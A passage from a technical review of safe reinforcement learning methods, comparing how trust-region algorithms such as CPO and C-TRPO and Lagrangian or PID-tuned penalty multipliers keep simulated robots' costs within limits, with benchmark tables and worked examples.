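| All 18 environments | 0.784, 0.593 | 0.240, 0.026 | 0.331, 0.018 |
| Point | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.565, 0.014 |
| Car | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.374, 0.022 |
| Doggo | 0.552, 1.065 | 0.000, 0.021 | 0.054, 0.019 |

On a task where PPO averages a cost of 100, a violation of 0.593 means a cost of about 70, and 0.018 means about 26.

This contradicted the 2017 paper, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. CPO's higher return doesn't excuse the violations, because much of it probably came from breaking the limit. The Doggo row is a little unfair to CPO, since plain TRPO had a violation of 1.513 there and the Lagrangian methods met the limit but learned almost nothing. But CPO also broke the limit with the two easier robots, where the Lagrangian methods earned a reasonable reward.

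The experiment had only three seeds per environment. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warn that the results don't show each algorithm's best performance. They also left out the cost shaping that the 2017 team had recommended, so they tested CPO's update rule without its safety margin. Even so, the gap between 0.593 and 0.018 is too large to explain by the small number of seeds, and Achiam had no obvious reason to make his own algorithm look bad.

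### Where the excess cost comes from

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors. However, TRPO-Lagrangian makes many of the same approximations and stayed close to the limit. A likely, more specific explanation is that CPO can repeat the same error at every update without ever compensating for it, though their experiment didn't test this.

The line search detects some of the error in CPO's linear approximation, but not the part that comes from visiting new states. Suppose this part adds 2 to the cost at every update. A policy at the limit of 25 then moves to 27. The next update removes the excess of 2 and adds another 2, so the cost stays at 27. If the estimated cost gradient is also twice its true size, each correction removes only half the excess, and the cost settles at 29. A Lagrangian penalty keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so a constant error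 can't keep the cost there indefinitely.

Sampling noise can lead CPO to overshoot the limit. The Safety Gym batches contained 30 episodes for the point and the car, compared with 50 to 3,300 in 2017. *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cost of 26, with a standard deviation of 26, for a CPO policy on a similar goal-reaching task. If single episodes vary that much, the average of 30 episodes has a standard error of about 4.8, nearly a fifth of the limit of 25. When a policy at the limit happens to average 20 in one batch, CPO treats the difference of 5 as slack and may use it up, which raises the next policy's true cost to about 30.

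Errors in the cost critic can distort the direction of a step as well as its size. Milosevic and colleagues added random noise to the cost critic's predictions while training a simulated ant with their trust-region method. The total excess cost over the run increased with the noise. The final reward was much less affected, so a good reward curve is poor evidence that the cost critic is accurate.

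Training can also start with a policy that exceeds the cost limit. An untrained robot that wanders through hazards may need many recovery steps before its trust region contains a feasible policy, and it incurs excess cost throughout them. CPO also resumes maximizing reward as soon as a single step can meet the limit, so it reaches the limit with no margin.

Finally, CPO's target is the limit itself. When reward and cost conflict, the best feasible policy is usually right at the limit, where even an unbiased error puts about half the policies above it. If the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4.8, the average excess is about 1.9 per episode. Keeping 95% of the policies within a limit of 25 would require a target of about 17, which would sacrifice some reward.

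A training log can help separate these causes if it records the predicted and measured changes in cost for each update. If the cost regularly rises by more than predicted, the surrogate or the critic is probably biased. If the prediction errors scatter widely around zero, larger batches are more likely to help.

### Projecting back to the feasible set

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits the update in two. It first takes the TRPO step, $x_R$, which ignores cost. If the result breaks the linearised limit, it then moves to the nearest point that meets it:

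$$x = x_R - \max\left(0,\; \frac{b^{\top}x_R + c}{b^{\top}L^{-1}b}\right)L^{-1}b.$$

Here $b$ is the cost gradient and $c$ the current excess, as before. The matrix $L$ defines "nearest". It is $H$ for distance in KL divergence, or the identity matrix for ordinary distance between parameters. (The appendix by Belouadah and colleagues prints this formula without the length of the reward step in the numerator, which would make the correction far too large.)

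PCPO needs no separate recovery rule, because a projection exists even when the policy starts far above the limit. But the projected point can lie outside the trust region. In the two-parameter case from the previous section, with an excess of 0.5, PCPO's step is (−0.15, −0.35). This step would remove the whole predicted excess, but its KL divergence is 3.6 times the allowed amount. The prediction is therefore least reliable when the policy is furthest above the limit.

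When the policy is below the cost limit, PCPO's main drawback is lost reward. With slack of 0.05 in the same example, PCPO gains 0.125 in predicted reward and CPO gains 0.164, although both use all the slack. The gap arises because CPO takes the best feasible step, while PCPO takes the feasible step closest to one that ignored cost. In Milosevic and colleagues' experiments, the ant's total excess cost over training was 251 with PCPO and 1,324 with CPO, but its final reward was only 1,710 with PCPO, against 3,107 with CPO. On a task where a racing car drives in a circle, PCPO had both higher excess cost and lower reward than CPO.

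### Solving for the policy before the network

First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS), by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), avoids CPO's linear approximation by first looking for the best policy of any form, whether or not a neural network can represent it. For given weights $\nu$ on cost and $\lambda$ on the KL divergence, that policy is

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi(a|s)\exp\left(\frac{A^{\pi}(s,a) - \nu A_C^{\pi}(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

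Suppose an action has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and $\lambda = 2$. The formula multiplies the action's probability by about 1.65 with no weight on cost ($\nu = 0$) and by about 0.61 with $\nu = 1$, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. FOCOPS then trains the network towards this target by ordinary gradient steps, which avoids the matrix calculations of CPO. Sun and colleagues found that those calculations made CPO take 22–32% longer to run.

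The target still uses the old policy's states and estimated advantages, and the network can only approximate it. FOCOPS also adjusts $\nu$ gradually with a learning rate, so it responds more slowly than CPO when cost newly exceeds the limit. Sun and colleagues add that FOCOPS has no effective way to recover a policy that starts above the limit. On two circle tasks with a limit of 25, its cost spiked above 100 in some of their episodes. In Milosevic and colleagues' experiments, FOCOPS had more total excess cost than CPO on seven of eight tasks. Its advantage is mainly speed and simplicity.

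### Changing the distance measure

Constrained trust region policy optimisation (C-TRPO), the method that Milosevic and colleagues proposed in 2025, builds the cost limit into the definition of distance. Let $m = d - J_C(\pi)$ be the old policy's slack and $u$ the predicted change in cost. The new distance is

$$\bar{D}_C(\pi'\|\pi) = \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi) + \beta\left[u - (m-u)\log\frac{m}{m-u}\right],$$

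where $\beta$ sets how strongly cost counts. The term in brackets is zero when the predicted cost doesn't change, and it grows as the increase approaches the slack. An increase larger than the slack would require the logarithm of a negative number, so the method sets the distance to infinity there. The ideal version uses the new policy's true cost in a closely related formula. Every policy above the limit is then infinitely far away, and a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies.

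To calculate a step, C-TRPO runs TRPO with the matrix $H$ replaced by

$$H + \frac{\beta}{m}\,bb^{\top}.$$

Steps that raise the cost now use up more of the trust region, and this effect grows as the slack shrinks. In the two-parameter case with slack of 0.30, CPO takes the plain TRPO step, which raises the predicted cost by 0.20. With $\beta = 1$, C-TRPO raises it by only 0.035 and keeps 75% of the reward gain. C-TRPO thus addresses Milosevic and colleagues' criticism that the limit does not affect CPO until the policy is close to it.

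The units of cost matter more here than in CPO. With slack of 10 per 1,000-step episode, $\beta = 1$ and a trust region of 0.01, an update can raise the predicted cost by at most about 0.44 if cost is measured per episode, but can use nearly all the slack if the same cost is measured per step. Interpreting the recommended $\beta$ of 1 therefore requires knowing which unit the code uses.

If the policy starts out unsafe, the slack is negative and the new distance is undefined, so C-TRPO takes the same kind of recovery step as CPO, within an ordinary KL trust region. Once the policy gets just below the limit, the tiny slack makes the cost term so large that training can get stuck there. Milosevic and colleagues therefore continue the recovery until the cost falls to 80% of the limit, for example 20 for a limit of 25. The algorithm then optimises reward until the cost passes 25 again. This gap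 between the two thresholds, known as hysteresis, also gives the policy a safety margin when it resumes optimising reward.

The hysteresis explains only part of C-TRPO's advantage. Adding it to CPO reduced violations and removing it from C-TRPO increased them, but C-TRPO without it still had less total excess cost than CPO with it.

C-TRPO's improvement over CPO varied a lot between tasks. In two tasks that limit a robot's speed, C-TRPO's total excess cost was 82% lower than CPO's for the ant and 91% lower for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. On three navigation tasks, the totals hardly changed: 2,460 against CPO's 2,532 for a point reaching goals, 2,626 against 2,701 for a point pushing a box, and 6,300 against 6,067 for a car pressing buttons. Speed costs are probably much easier to predict, because a robot can sense and control its speed at every step, while navigation costs depend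 on where the hazards are.

The headline comparison hides this because it pools all eight tasks, and C-TRPO counts as "probably safe" at the end of training. Three of the eight tasks ended above the limit of 25, including the car pressing buttons at 36.8, but the plain average of the final costs is 23.3 because lower costs on other tasks offset the excess, the same error cancellation that occurs across episodes.

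### Combining a penalty with a trust region

Sun and colleagues' method, feasible constraint policy optimisation (FCPO), deals with unsafe starting policies by replacing the strict limit with a penalty. In the notation used here, it looks for the policy inside the trust region that maximises

$$L(\pi') - \sigma\max\left(0,\; L_C(\pi') - d\right),$$

where $L$ and $L_C$ are the surrogates for reward and cost. Any policy is a permissible answer, so the problem has a solution even when no policy in the trust region meets the limit.

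The penalty is "exact", meaning that a finite $\sigma$ can give the same answer as the strict limit, but $\sigma$ must be at least as large as the weight $\nu$ that CPO would calculate. In the two-parameter case with an excess of 0.28, $\nu$ was 4, so $\sigma = 1$ would leave the predicted cost 0.08 above the limit. With an excess of 0.5, which no single step can remove, $\sigma = 5$ gives nearly the same step as CPO's recovery rule but loses slightly less reward.

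Sun and colleagues prove that ideal updates, which include an allowance for the surrogate's error, keep a feasible policy feasible and never increase an infeasible policy's violation. Like CPO's team, they then drop the allowance because it would make the steps too small. The trust-region version has the same kind of worst-case overshoot as CPO, plus any excess the step couldn't remove. The experimental code departs further from the theory by using PPO's clipping of probability ratios.

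FCPO stayed within the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks. On the other two, which involved steering a point and a car to goals, it averaged 29.8 and 31.4, both higher than CPO's 26.5 and 30.3. Across penalties from 5 to 40, the car's cost stayed between 29.3 and 29.9 and the point's never fell below 27. If the penalty had been too small, an eightfold increase should have made more difference, so the problem more likely lies in the cost estimates that the penalty acts on.

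### The 2026 benchmark

Belouadah and colleagues compared these methods on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives results for seven tasks, averaged over the last fifth of training after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the values. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | CPO reward | CPO cost | C-TRPO reward | C-TRPO cost |
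|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,056 | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 3,043 | 18.0 ± 0.7 |
| Humanoid | 6,213 | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 5,451 | 15.9 ± 0.8 |
| Hopper | 1,639 | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 1,597 | 23.2 ± 1.6 |
| PointGoal | 22.6 | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 19.3 | 24.8 ± 0.2 |
| PointButton | 7.0 | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 6.5 | 28.9 ± 0.7 |
| CarGoal | 26.7 | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 23.1 | 28.3 ± 0.5 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 0.65 | 34.8 ± 1.4 |

C-TRPO also stayed within the limit on HalfCheetah (15.3) and Swimmer (16.5), so it met the limit on all five locomotion tasks. However, it exceeded the limit on three of the four navigation tasks. PCPO was similar, with costs of 18.5 on Ant, 14.7 on Humanoid and 22.5 on Hopper, but 27.1 on PointGoal. Its lower costs again came with lower reward, at 1,729 on Ant.

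These baselines come from a paper that proposes a competing method, and the team ran its experiments in OmniSafe. If they used the CPO code with the sign and unit errors described in the previous section, those errors partly account for the CPO results. But Milosevic and colleagues measured similar costs on CarButton in their own experiments, 33.5 for CPO and 36.8 for C-TRPO, so the excess there isn't limited to one paper.

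The C-TRPO results matter most for judging guarantees, because the ideal version of C-TRPO has the strongest guarantee. Milosevic and colleagues prove that a run of this version that starts below the limit never crosses it and eventually reaches the best feasible policy. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, exact costs and a policy that can represent any behaviour. On CarButton, the practical version finished 39% above the limit.

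The run didn't meet the theorem's assumptions, so this result doesn't refute it. With an average cost of 34.8 over the last fifth of training, an implementation that follows the published algorithm would have spent most of that time in recovery, which doesn't use the special distance measure. The recovery steps, which are meant only to lower the cost, failed to get it below 25. The limit was attainable, since Belouadah and colleagues' own method averaged 23.4 with about the same reward. The estimated cost gradient is therefore a more likely cause of the violation than the shape of the trust region.

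A guarantee for ideal updates can still be a reason to prefer one design over another, and C-TRPO's theory seems to have led to a real improvement on the locomotion tasks. But the guarantee can't be used to predict how far a particular run will exceed its limit. The share of updates spent in recovery is more informative, because the theorem gives almost no protection to a run that is mostly in recovery.

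## Adjusting a penalty during training

In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods stayed closest to the limit, and they are also the simplest. A Lagrangian method, also known as a primal-dual method, trains the policy on reward minus a multiple of the cost and adjusts the multiple as training goes on. It looks for the solution of

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\;\; J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_C(\pi) - d\right).$$

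Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier, unrelated to the trust-region $\lambda$ in CPO's formulas. With $\lambda$ fixed, finding the best policy is ordinary reinforcement learning. After each batch, the algorithm adds a learning rate times $J_C(\pi) - d$ to $\lambda$ and keeps the result at zero or above. PDO, the penalty method from the Ant-Circle run, uses the same rule.

The method is popular largely because it takes little code to implement. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-learning algorithms, shows a two-line change to the policy update that subtracts $\lambda$ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, then divides by $1+\lambda$ so that a large multiplier doesn't make the steps too big. The method needs no matrix calculations and no special recovery rule for a policy that starts far above the limit. The same change works for off-policy algorithms,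 whereas CPO needs a fresh batch from the current policy for every update.

The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the Safety Gym scores might suggest. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that moves more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Safety during training would instead require a multiplier that keeps up with the policy. Other guarantees cover only the average over a run, where policies below the limit can offset those above it. Even the last policy can be unsafe. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard primal-dual method was still oscillating at the end, and its final policy violated the constraint. The paper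 proposes two variants whose last policy does converge, but this gives little assurance that earlier policies are safe.

### Delay, overshoot and oscillation

Suppose an agent learns a new skill and its cost jumps from 20 to 60 per episode, under a limit of 25. The penalty multiplier is at zero because the policy had been safe, and it must reach 3.5 to reverse the rise. With a learning rate of 0.01, each update adds 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35, so the multiplier needs ten updates to reach 3.5. At 20 episodes per update, the agent accumulates 7,000 units of cost above the limit during those updates.

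Some implementations make the wait longer by passing the violation to an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales its steps. The multiplier $\lambda$ then moves by roughly the learning rate at each update, however large the violation is. With a learning rate of 0.035, as in SafePO's example settings, and an excess of 35, the rule above would reach a weight of 3.5 in three updates, but steps of 0.035 would take 100. Plotting $\lambda$ over a run shows whether its steps grow with the violation or stay close to the learning rate.

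When the multiplier reaches 3.5, the cost stops rising but is still above the limit of 25. Suppose that each later update changes the cost by $3.5 - \lambda$. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above 25, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit, about 16 updates later. By then it is about 7, twice the value needed to hold the cost steady. The cost therefore keeps falling, in this example to zero, and the agent loses much of its reward. Eventually the multiplier drops below 3.5 and the cost starts to rise again.

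Stooke and colleagues recognised that the plain multiplier update is an integral controller, the control engineering term for a controller that adds up past errors. In their runs, the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

A higher learning rate shortens the delay, but a very high one makes the multiplier start to behave like an on-off switch. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a fixed policy with average cost $c$ and cost limit $d$. The multiplier's objective is then $\lambda(d-c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$, so even with a perfect cost estimate the exact solution is zero when $c$ is below $d$ and the largest allowed value when $c$ is above it. Stooke and colleagues saw this switching with Doggo, the four-legged robot, on a button-pressing task. A learning rate of 0.1 removed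 the cost oscillations, but the penalty swung between its extremes and the final reward was lower.

Starting with a high multiplier also reduces reward. After the division by $1+\lambda$, the reward's weight in the update is 22% at $\lambda = 3.5$ and 9% at $\lambda = 10$. The multiplier also falls slowly. With a cost limit of 25 and a learning rate of 0.01, it can fall by at most 0.25 per update, because cost can't be negative. From 10, it needs at least 26 updates to reach 3.5, even if the agent does nothing dangerous. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that a large starting value or learning rate may give low reward, and that a small one may lead to violations.

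### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral controller with a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the standard tool for keeping a temperature or a speed at a set value. The multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\right),$$

with three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$, and three signals:

$$\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\; I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1})\right).$$

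Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the plain method, with $K_I$ as the learning rate.

The proportional term responds to the current violation. In the example, a $K_P$ of 0.05 contributes 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 immediately. The integral term only has to supply the remaining 1.75, which takes five updates instead of ten.

This term also damps the oscillation, because it shrinks as the cost comes down. In the simple model where each update changes the cost by $3.5 - \lambda$, the excess $e$ approximately follows

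$$\ddot{e} + K_P\,\dot{e} + K_I\,e = 0,$$

the equation of a weight on a spring, with $K_P$ as the friction. Without friction the swings never die out. With $K_P = 0.05$, each swing is about 44% as large as the one before, and the cost bottoms out near 10 instead of zero. With $K_P = 0.2$, the cost starts to fall immediately and settles at the limit without dropping below it.

The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term is zero at the limit, where the agent still has a reason to take risks. With the proportional term alone and a $K_P$ of 0.05, a penalty weight of 3.5 requires a permanent excess of 70 over the limit. The integral keeps its value when the violation ends. It also can't go below zero, so a long safe period doesn't make it negative and delay the response to a later violation.

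The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even below the limit. If the cost goes from 10 to 20 under a limit of 25, with $K_P$ and $K_D$ both at 0.05, the derivative term adds 0.5 and the proportional term subtracts 0.25, so the penalty is positive before any violation. The derivative term is zero when the cost falls, so it doesn't hold back a recovery. But it is sensitive to noise. If the measured cost of a batch has a standard error of 4.8, as in the earlier Safety Gym estimate, the difference between two batches has a standard deviation of about 6.8 even when the true cost hasn't changed. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative signals, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the delay.

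They tested the controller on top of PPO in Safety Gym and tuned the gains by hand. Under the plain update, the cost in most environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. On Doggo's button task, with cost limits from 50 to 200, adding a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations and kept the reward high. They then varied $K_I$ over a wide range in four environments, with four runs per setting, and measured the total violations in each run. Proportional control lowered this total in all four environments for any $K_I$ below 0.1. In a separate test on the button task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

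This is good evidence that the oscillation comes from the update rule and that a small change can largely remove it. However, the limits were generous. Ray and colleagues had used 25, and at that limit Doggo learned almost nothing under either Lagrangian method, so runs at 50 or 200 don't show that Doggo would have learned at 25 with PID control.

Gains tuned on one task may not suit another whose rewards have a different scale. Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the right multiplier ten times larger, so the old gains have only a tenth of their former effect. Stooke and colleagues fix this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. On a simple goal task, training then looked nearly identical with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

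### How much depends on the gains

Later tests of PID control have had mixed results. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after a lot of tuning. When a car had to steer to goals, average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the worst 1% of episodes had costs of at least 83 with PID control and at least 64 without it.

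In *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with 25 different fixed multipliers on each of four navigation tasks. The best multiplier differed from task to task, and higher values gave clearly lower reward. Updating the multiplier automatically with the plain method matched the best fixed value on two tasks and beat it on the other two. But training was riskier with the automatic update, which increased reward first and came back under the limit later, while the fixed multiplier was more cautious throughout. The automatic update is the obvious choice in a simulator, but on a real machine a good estimate of the multiplier, perhaps from a simulator, could prevent much of the early harm.

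They then compared the plain update with proportional-integral control. The table shows how often the cost exceeded the limit of 25 after the run first reached it.

| Task | Plain update | Proportional-integral control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control shifts the stability problem to the choice of gains. They tried only one setting, with both gains at 0.0001, which was very slow. At an excess of 25, the integral term adds 0.0025 per update, so it needs 400 updates to reach a weight of 1. The failure on the Goal task is therefore probably due more to the gains than to the method. Still, a method that fails this badly with the wrong gains is hard to use on a machine that allows no trial runs.

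Having several limits makes tuning harder. *LOCU* (2026) tested PID control on a task with more than one cost and found only a narrow range of settings, such as a $K_I$ of 0.001, that held the costs fairly steadily at their limits. *SPPID* (2026) shows that PID control of multipliers corresponds to augmented Lagrangian methods, a known family of constrained optimisation methods that add a quadratic penalty to the usual Lagrangian. This makes the PID rule look less ad hoc, but it doesn't show how to set the gains.

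*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the tuning with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC continually estimates how factors other than the multiplier, such as noise or a newly learned skill, are changing the cost, and adjusts the multiplier to cancel their effect. It also starts with a target near the current cost and tightens it towards the limit, so that the early penalty isn't too abrupt. The next table gives the share of training spent in violation on two tasks, pushing a box with a car and steering a racing car to goals.

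| Base algorithm and task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

The method improves greatly on PID control in most rows of the table, but barely at all in the last, where the base algorithm, TD3, learns off-policy. Every setting Zhang and colleagues tried beat PID control, so they describe the method as robust to its settings. However, on RacecarGoal with PPO, the violation rate ranged from 20% to 70% depending on a single gain. Even in the best row of the table, the policy exceeds its limit for more than a quarter of training.

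### Scaling the correction by steepness

A fixed proportional gain does not change with how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. A strong correction overshoots where a small parameter change moves the cost a lot, and a weak correction takes too long where the cost barely responds. Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses the cost gradient to set the gain.

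Let $g$ be the current excess over the limit and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. To first order, the smallest parameter change that removes the excess is

$$-\frac{g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g.$$

Removing everything at once would be risky with noisy estimates, so CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of this step. It builds the step into the training objective as a penalty, which is equivalent to using an effective multiplier of

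$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\, g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ordinary multiplier $\lambda$ continues to follow the plain update.

The second term acts as a proportional term with a gain of about $\alpha/\|\nabla g\|^2$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a gradient of length 4, the gain is 0.05, and the term adds 1.75 at an excess of 35, as in the PID example. If the gradient is twice as long, the term adds only 0.44. The term is zero at or below the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues prove that a small enough step reduces the violation, but only if the violation is above a threshold that depends on $\alpha$ and the gradients. Below that threshold, the effect of the reward can outweigh the term, and the ordinary multiplier has to remove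 the remaining violation.

The next table compares final reward and cost on the nine tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The settings are the same as in the earlier benchmark results for CPO and C-TRPO.

| Task | CSPO: reward, cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward, cost | PID: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232, 24.5 | 3,134, 24.3 | 3,190, 25.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,497, 18.0 | 6,415, 25.5 | 6,417, 26.4 |
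| HalfCheetah | 2,008, 15.5 | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 |
| Hopper | 1,692, 7.1 | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 |
| Swimmer | 91, 4.8 | 64, 30.5 | 67, 24.7 |
| PointGoal | 23.8, 23.7 | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 |
| PointButton | 10.2, 24.4 | 9.1, 24.1 | 1.4, 24.0 |
| CarGoal | 27.1, 24.0 | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 |
| CarButton | 0.70, 23.4 | 0.52, 25.8 | −1.36, 32.7 |

CSPO is the only one of the three methods whose average cost is within the limit on every task. Its lead in reward is often small, and on Ant and Humanoid its confidence interval overlaps those of the other two. On HalfCheetah, it earns clearly less reward than PID control, and also less than FOCOPS (2,871) and C-TRPO (2,749), all of which stay within the limit. CSPO's cost on that task is 15.5, well below the limit.

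The poor PID results on the navigation tasks call for some caution because the paper's table of settings doesn't list the three gains. Badly chosen gains are a plausible explanation, given Spoor and colleagues' experience with the Goal task. PPO-Lagrangian is probably the fairer comparison.

CSPO's main advantage over PPO-Lagrangian is that it recovers from violations faster. Its average violation lasted 3.1 epochs on PointGoal, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian and 6.5 for PID control. On Ant, the figures were 5.2, 14.0 and 8.9. But the violation counts on Ant were almost the same, 123 for CSPO and 122 for PPO-Lagrangian. These must be counts of epochs in violation, since 122 separate violations averaging 14 epochs each wouldn't fit into a run of 500 epochs. CSPO therefore seems to have spent about as long above the limit on Ant as PPO-Lagrangian, but in shorter, more frequent spells.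 On PointGoal, CSPO also had a lower count, 66 compared with 112.

An older method, augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO), recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. APPO adds a similar quadratic penalty but doesn't scale it by steepness. Belouadah and colleagues explain that CSPO corrects more gently by design where the cost is steep, to avoid overshooting and to keep reward. On Humanoid, CSPO's recoveries took 6.2 epochs in the steepest regions and 2.3 in the flattest. Whether the slower recovery is worthwhile depends on the harm done in the extra epochs.

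CSPO is less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, but a starting value of 0.1 still made it overcautious for the whole run. CSPO also adds a setting, $\alpha$, which Belouadah and colleagues fixed at 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A version that adjusted $\alpha$ automatically controlled the cost about as well but didn't consistently achieve higher reward.

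The method depends on an accurate cost gradient, and Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient becomes noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly. This noise probably tends to make the correction too weak, which is the unsafe direction, because random noise adds to the gradient's squared length on average and makes the cost look steeper than it is. Clipping and smoothing the scale factor limit this error, but the choice of clipping bounds then matters. The paper's pseudocode for the scale factor omits a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that appears in its definition of the constraint. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this makes the scale factor up to 10,000 times larger before clipping, so anyone reimplementing CSPO should check how often the clipping is active.

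### Choosing between a multiplier and a trust region

The strongest argument for a multiplier is that it accumulates constraint violations, so it can correct the kind of repeated error that leaves CPO above the cost limit. It is also easier to implement correctly, as the sign and unit errors in OmniSafe's CPO code show. Achiam, who co-developed CPO, switched to PID-controlled multipliers after the Safety Gym results.

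CPO has the advantage of adjusting the penalty quickly, because it calculates a new weight from each batch. This speed matters most where a short burst of high cost does permanent damage, but it helps only if the batch contains enough evidence of the danger.

TRPO-Lagrangian combines the two ideas, using a trust region to limit how far each update can go and a multiplier to correct persistent errors. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TRPO violated the constraint for less of its training than PPO did on both tasks under all three ways of updating the multiplier, although the results varied a lot between seeds. For most online training, a sensible starting point is probably a small trust region and a multiplier with a proportional term, using gains tested first in a simulator with the same reward and cost scales.

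## Estimating costs where the policy has rarely been

Even a small trust region and a well-tuned multiplier depend on a cost estimate, which comes from the latest batch, a cost critic, or both. That estimate is usually least reliable in the states a drifting policy is about to enter.

### Accidents missing from the batch

Suppose an accident costs 500 and happens at most once per episode. The table shows how often a batch contains no accident at all.

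| Accident rate | Average cost per episode | No accident in 100 episodes | No accident in 30 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 90% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 in 20 | 25 | 0.6% | 21% |

The measured cost is correct on average but often far too low. When the accident's probability is 1 in 1,000, about 90% of batches of 100 have a measured cost of zero, and the rest have a measured cost of at least 5, ten times the true average. So in most updates, the batch's recorded costs do not penalize a change that makes the accident more likely.

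A batch of episodes without accidents is weak evidence that a policy is safe. With no accidents in 100 episodes, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is about 3%, which here would mean an average cost of 15. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accident-free episodes from the same policy, and an online learner will have changed its policy many times by then. If updates raise the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, the next batch of 100 episodes will almost certainly reveal the change, but only through the accidents in it, about five on average.

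A cost critic can help because it can spread the evidence from one accident over the states that led up to it. But its estimates also have errors, and they tend to be too low.

### Why critics predict too little cost

Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two averages 9. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 8. An algorithm that favours actions with low predicted cost will therefore tend to pick those whose cost the critic has underestimated.

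The error can then build up. A critic usually learns from the cost of one step plus its own prediction for the next state, so an underestimate in one state lowers the estimates for the states before it. If every step adds an error of −0.1, the total can reach −10 at a discount factor of 0.99.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) points out that Lagrangian methods minimise predicted cost only when the multiplier is above zero. The bias is therefore likely to be strongest while the algorithm is trying to bring the cost down. The paper also explains why errors matter more for cost than for reward. Reward estimates can be far off and still useful if they rank the actions correctly, but the algorithm has to compare the cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25, the true cost 26 and the estimate 24, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Methods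 that adjust the multiplier from recorded episode costs avoid this mistake, even if their critic is biased.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests for the bias in CPO and in PID-controlled multipliers. On several tasks, the critics' predictions were consistently lower than the true discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of its cause. The minimisation argument fits best where an algorithm directly picks the action with the lowest predicted cost, which CPO and PID control do only indirectly. A shortage of unsafe samples could produce much the same pattern.

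### Old data and forgotten accidents

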